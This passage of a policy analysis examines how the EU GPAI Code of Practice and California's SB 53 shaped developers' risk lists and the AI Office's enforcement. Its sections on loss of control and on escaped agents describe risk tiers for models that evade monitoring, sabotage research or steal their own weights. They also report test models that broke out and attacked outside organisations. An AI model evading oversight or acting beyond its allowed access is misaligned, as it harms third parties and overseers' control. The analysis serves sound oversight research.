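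Loss of control is better evidence that the Code made a difference, at least at OpenAI. Within this area, OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked only AI self-improvement. Deception, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards were "research categories", which OpenAI studied without setting thresholds. The 2026 document has three tiers that combine autonomy with the ability to deceive. At the middle tier, a model can reliably avoid detection across a range of tests, including when people monitor its written reasoning. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, apart from the parts about self-improvement, but they are written criteria that a model can meet.

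The Code and California's statute both contributed to this. OpenAI's description begins with language from the Code about the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second half, which comes from the statute, covers models that evade their developer's control, or that do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

Google had this risk on its list before the Code, having tracked autonomy since 2024 and deceptive alignment since February 2025. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of advanced AI research models. Flynn and colleagues write that it did so because such models might act without direction while helping to build other AI. They may have had the Code in mind, though the concern was not new.

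### Other reasons a list might grow

California law is the main alternative to the EU Code as an explanation for any changes in developers' risk lists. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It defines these risks using the same 50-casualty and billion-dollar figures as OpenAI. The law counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or one of a few serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

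That definition covers three of the Code's four risks in some form and omits manipulation. Its closest provision is theft by false pretences, which might cover a model that defrauded people on a huge scale by itself, but not a person who used a model to deceive voters. When manipulation appears in a document written for both laws, as OpenAI's was, the EU is therefore the more likely cause. The timing makes the case stronger for Google, which added manipulation a week before the governor signed the California bill.

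SB 53 could still spread the Code's list indirectly. The law, as quoted by METR, requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company could decide that the Code is one of these. It might then consider manipulation because of California law, although the idea would have come from the EU.

International pledges better explain why companies have frameworks than which risks those frameworks cover. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks, and Google cites those commitments among its influences. But the companies could still choose which risks to include. OpenAI was already tracking persuasion before the summit and dropped it afterwards, so the pledge did not keep manipulation on its list.

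Companies also copy one another, which can shorten their risk lists as well as lengthen them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had based its five criteria for tracking a risk partly on Meta's framework, and that its system of reports paralleled Anthropic's. Meta, which later refused to sign the Code, therefore helped shape the test that OpenAI used when it dropped persuasion from its list.

The models themselves may be the strongest influence on the entries for cyber offence and loss of control. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which it said dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's finding that Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold and to a break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models during testing.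 OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

It then made continuous monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which added about 20% to the computing they needed. It could have taken these steps without a European rule. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra. If the rewritten framework gives more prominence to loss of control, the break-in will explain the change at least as well as the Code does.

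Neither company describes a comparable shock for manipulation in its published explanations. Manipulation is therefore the best test of the Code's influence, but an unusual one, because a rule has its most visible effect on risks that companies would otherwise neglect. The Code probably has a larger effect on manipulation than on the other three risks.

### METR's model framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a developer's list might look like if it started from the Code. METR first based the example on the Code's third draft, then adapted it to the final text in August 2025. The imaginary developer always selects the Code's four risks and then looks for others. METR reminds readers to set tiers for every risk they select, "not just the four key risks".

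For cyber offence, METR suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For loss of control, it suggests two tiers. The first, for automated AI research, applies when a model succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed. The second, for sabotage inside an AI company, applies to models that could, for instance, corrupt safety research or steal a copy of themselves.

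For harmful manipulation, METR quotes the Code, tells the developer to define a measurable tier, and leaves the space for it blank. It suggests safeguards, such as banning manipulative uses and working with social media platforms, and lists two studies of persuasion as possible tests. It gives several examples of how the harm might unfold for each of cyber-attacks, weapons and AI research, but none for manipulation. METR had no commercial reason to avoid the subject, so OpenAI's empty tier nine months later may reflect difficulty in defining one as well as reluctance, although Google had written a threshold in the meantime.

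METR leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons too. It reasons that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that AI can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. OpenAI reached a similar result by a different argument. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but people who try to write measurable tiers have repeatedly ended up covering only the first two.

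The imaginary developer in the example publishes the risks it considered for each model, with its reasons for including or excluding them, which is more openness than the Code requires. If real signatories did this, outsiders could see whether a company had considered discrimination and excluded it from its list or had never considered it.

In November 2025 METR revised the example to cover California's SB 53 as well, with a key showing which passages came from the Code, the California law, or neither. METR also added a condition, absent from the August version, that a risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The example shows what following the Code involves in practice, but not that any company has done so.

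### The rest of the industry

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared companies' practices with the Code's safety and security measures in the month the final text appeared. The comparison is a useful baseline because anything companies were already doing by then can't be a result of signing, though it might be a response to the drafts. But a company's procedures can match the Code's even if its list of risks doesn't. For example, a company can evaluate models, bring in outside testers and report incidents as the Code specifies, but only for risks involving weapons.

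Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each have a framework and signed the safety chapter, but this does not show that signing added a risk to any of their lists. As with OpenAI's document, it is unclear whether an entry in Anthropic's separate document for EU and California law also changes the company's global policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mistral had no framework on METR's list and therefore no comparable published baseline, so its first framework could owe a great deal to the Code.

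The results for OpenAI and Google may not apply to these five. Those two companies had large safety teams and some of the oldest frameworks in the industry, so they had less to learn from the Code about weapons or cyber offence than a newcomer would. The Code could have a much larger effect on a company writing its first list, but the rule used here would detect that effect only if the company had said publicly which risks it was tracking before.

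## What reporting and enforcement have revealed since signing

A company's safety framework sets out what it intends to do. The Model Report it sends to the AI Office is the best record of whether the company assessed all four risks for a particular model, but outsiders normally can't read it. The regulator's actions give a partial view. Since August 2026 they have mostly concerned cyber offence and loss of control, although the Code seems to have changed companies' policies most on manipulation.

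### What signatories must file

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | Main contents | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Within five business days of the company approving it | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts and reasons for any changes | A summary, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model Report | Before the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases | Risks identified, scenarios, test results, safeguards and reasons for release | A summary, on the same condition |
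| Serious-incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | What happened, the model's part in it and the company's response | Nothing that the Code requires |

The Model Report is the most useful of these for judging a company's conduct. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office can therefore see whether a company tested for manipulation with real conversations or a short questionnaire. It can also see how the company searched for risks beyond the four.

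A company may remove from the public summary any information that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model. They did this before the Code existed, and they largely choose what to include. A company may therefore have assessed manipulation even if its system card has no section on it, and including a section doesn't prove that the result affected the decision to release the model.

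Google's research paper on its Gemini 3 Pro trials gives detailed evidence that the company measures manipulation, but the results may not have affected the model's launch. OpenAI's public position is weaker because its framework sets no threshold for manipulation.

Either company could have identified a fifth systemic risk in a Model Report without adding it to its public framework. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company published a summary or chose to discuss it.

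### A year of private discussions

The AI Office was receiving information before it could impose penalties. The European Commission writes that the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025. It calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and planned to continue or even intensify them once its enforcement powers began.

The discussions were meant to improve how companies assess and reduce systemic risks, which suggests that the AI Office saw room for improvement. But in its account, the Commission doesn't name a company, a risk or a change that anyone made. A signatory might have added a test for manipulation because an official asked for one, and no public document would record the reason. Comparing published frameworks could miss this kind of effect.

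The discussions also make it harder to tell why some companies later received a formal request and others did not. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had not contacted every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. A company that received no request may have satisfied the AI Office, or may simply have answered the same questions earlier.

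### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

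Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission wanted to know how some of the most advanced developers secured their models and buildings to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access the companies gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. In separate requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

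She gave much the same account in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she described three topics to the Commission's scientific advisers and, in a speech in Dublin, listed them as security, external evaluation and monitoring.

None of these topics is about how a company decides which risks to assess, but the AI Office may still have asked about it. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to assess systemic risks. The full questionnaires could have covered the four specified risks, the search for others, or both.

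Starting with security and outside evaluation is also practical, because questions about them test large parts of a company's safety work at once. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards against every kind of misuse, and an evaluator with too little access can't check any of the company's conclusions. The answers give less information about whether the company looked for the right risks.

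Companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

### AI agents that escaped from tests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission something more specific to investigate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

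It is unclear how well the duty to report incidents worked. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. But Euractiv's August article links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both could be right if OpenAI published its post before notifying the EU. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so publishing first wouldn't by itself mean that OpenAI was late.

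In October the Commission questioned both companies in more detail. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of reporting by Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
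- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested

The question about changes to risk assessment comes closest to covering how the companies identify risks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers should show whether either company reconsidered its list of risks after the incidents or only improved its defences.

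The incidents are not good evidence that the Code's list is too short. A model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers raises concerns about loss of control and cyber offence, which are both on the list. OpenAI had difficulty assessing and containing a risk that it already tracked.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release.

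People familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested a different basis for a case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it also covers risks from a model's development, but that wording has to be reconciled with the exemption. One possible reading is that the exemption protects ordinary experiments but not a test that affects outside organisations, although a court might disagree.

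Signing the Code doesn't settle whether the Act covers testing, because the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act. The question matters particularly for loss of control, because a model can escape from its developer during testing, whereas it can help a customer commit fraud only after release. If the Act doesn't cover testing, a company could have a duty to assess the risk of loss of control and still face no penalty when it happens in the laboratory.

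Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not found either company in breach or fined either one over the incidents.

In a formal case, companies can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings before it imposes any fine. These procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, have been in force since 10 August 2026. They also protect confidential information, so even a formal investigation might reveal little about what a company wrote in its Model Report.

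### Guidance and the next review of the list

Most of the official work on the Code since July 2025 has dealt with how to carry it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October 2026, covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It interprets Commitment 8, under which a signatory must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. It also includes a checklist for assigning these roles. A company could follow all of this advice without changing which risks it assesses.

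According to the European Commission, the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments and supplement pre-release tests.

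This could be particularly useful for assessing manipulation, because data from real conversations could show whether a model was influencing people in ways that an experiment missed. But a company would have to collect that data without invading its users' privacy, and people would already have been exposed to the model by the time the company had the data.

None of this work adds a risk to the four. A full review was not overdue in December 2026. The AI Office's review is due every two years, as the chairs had suggested, which means by July 2027 if counted from publication. The escaped agents didn't require a new entry on the list, though they might seem an obvious reason for one of the emergency updates that the chairs also wanted to allow.

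New warnings could also come from the AI Office's Scientific Panel, which the European Commission describes as a group of 60 independent experts who advise on systemic risks and can alert the AI Office to them. Three of its members, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Safety and Security Chapter, and Samwald chaired the working group responsible for the list. They know the list's weaknesses better than most people, but they may be less inclined to question their own choices.

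The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The last topic could revive the concern about the speed of AI research, which the chairs had dropped from the list. If the panel warned about it, signatories would have to consider it in their open-ended search. The Commission has announced the meeting's subjects but no conclusions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time.

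A simple majority of the scientific panel can issue an alert, after which the Commission can request information, evaluate a model or designate it as having systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can therefore press for action on an unlisted risk before the next review, but the Commission decides how to respond.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, might bring different subjects to the AI Office. It met on 16 November and, according to Uuk, discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. Companion apps are relevant to both manipulation and public mental health. The forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two chairs. CDT had wanted the Code to name more risks, including sexual-abuse imagery.

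Lawmakers addressed sexual-abuse imagery outside the Code. The June 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It protects victims more strongly than listing the risk among the Code's examples would. But it applies to AI systems, so a developer whose model other firms could adapt to generate such material still has a reason to consider the risk in its Model Report.

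### Who checks what companies report

The AI Office depends heavily on companies' own accounts of their models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the campaign groups The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA warned European leaders that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with stronger measures where necessary, up to fining companies and removing models from the market.

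In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe article by Pisonero Hernández. The chairs had supported a safety unit of 100, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. Even so, 40 people is a small number to check long technical reports from several of the world's largest technology companies and investigate incidents.

Outside evaluators could do some of the checking if they are competent and independent of the company they evaluate. The AI Office has drafted a system for scoring them on both, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing and must be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The expertise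 requirement could be hard to meet for manipulation, because someone who tests models for hacking skills doesn't necessarily know how to run an experiment on persuasion.

Even a well-qualified evaluator may see only what the company chooses to show. The AI Office is therefore considering "embedded evaluations", which would give outsiders much the same access as employees to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Its questions include which systemic risks this method suits best and whether evaluators should see models used only internally. The escaped agents are a good argument for such access, because an evaluator who sees a model just before its release can't observe what it did during earlier tests.

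The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs recommended, and a complaints tool for the public. An employee could use the whistleblower channel to report, for example, that a company spent one afternoon on a search for risks that it described as thorough in its Model Report. An outside test of the finished model would not detect that kind of failure.

The workshop will also discuss what embedded evaluators may publish. The AI Office asks when a company could delay a report or remove parts of it, and whether the published version should show what the company removed and whether that affects the conclusions. If companies had to disclose removals, the results of a manipulation test could stay secret, but readers would know that the test existed.
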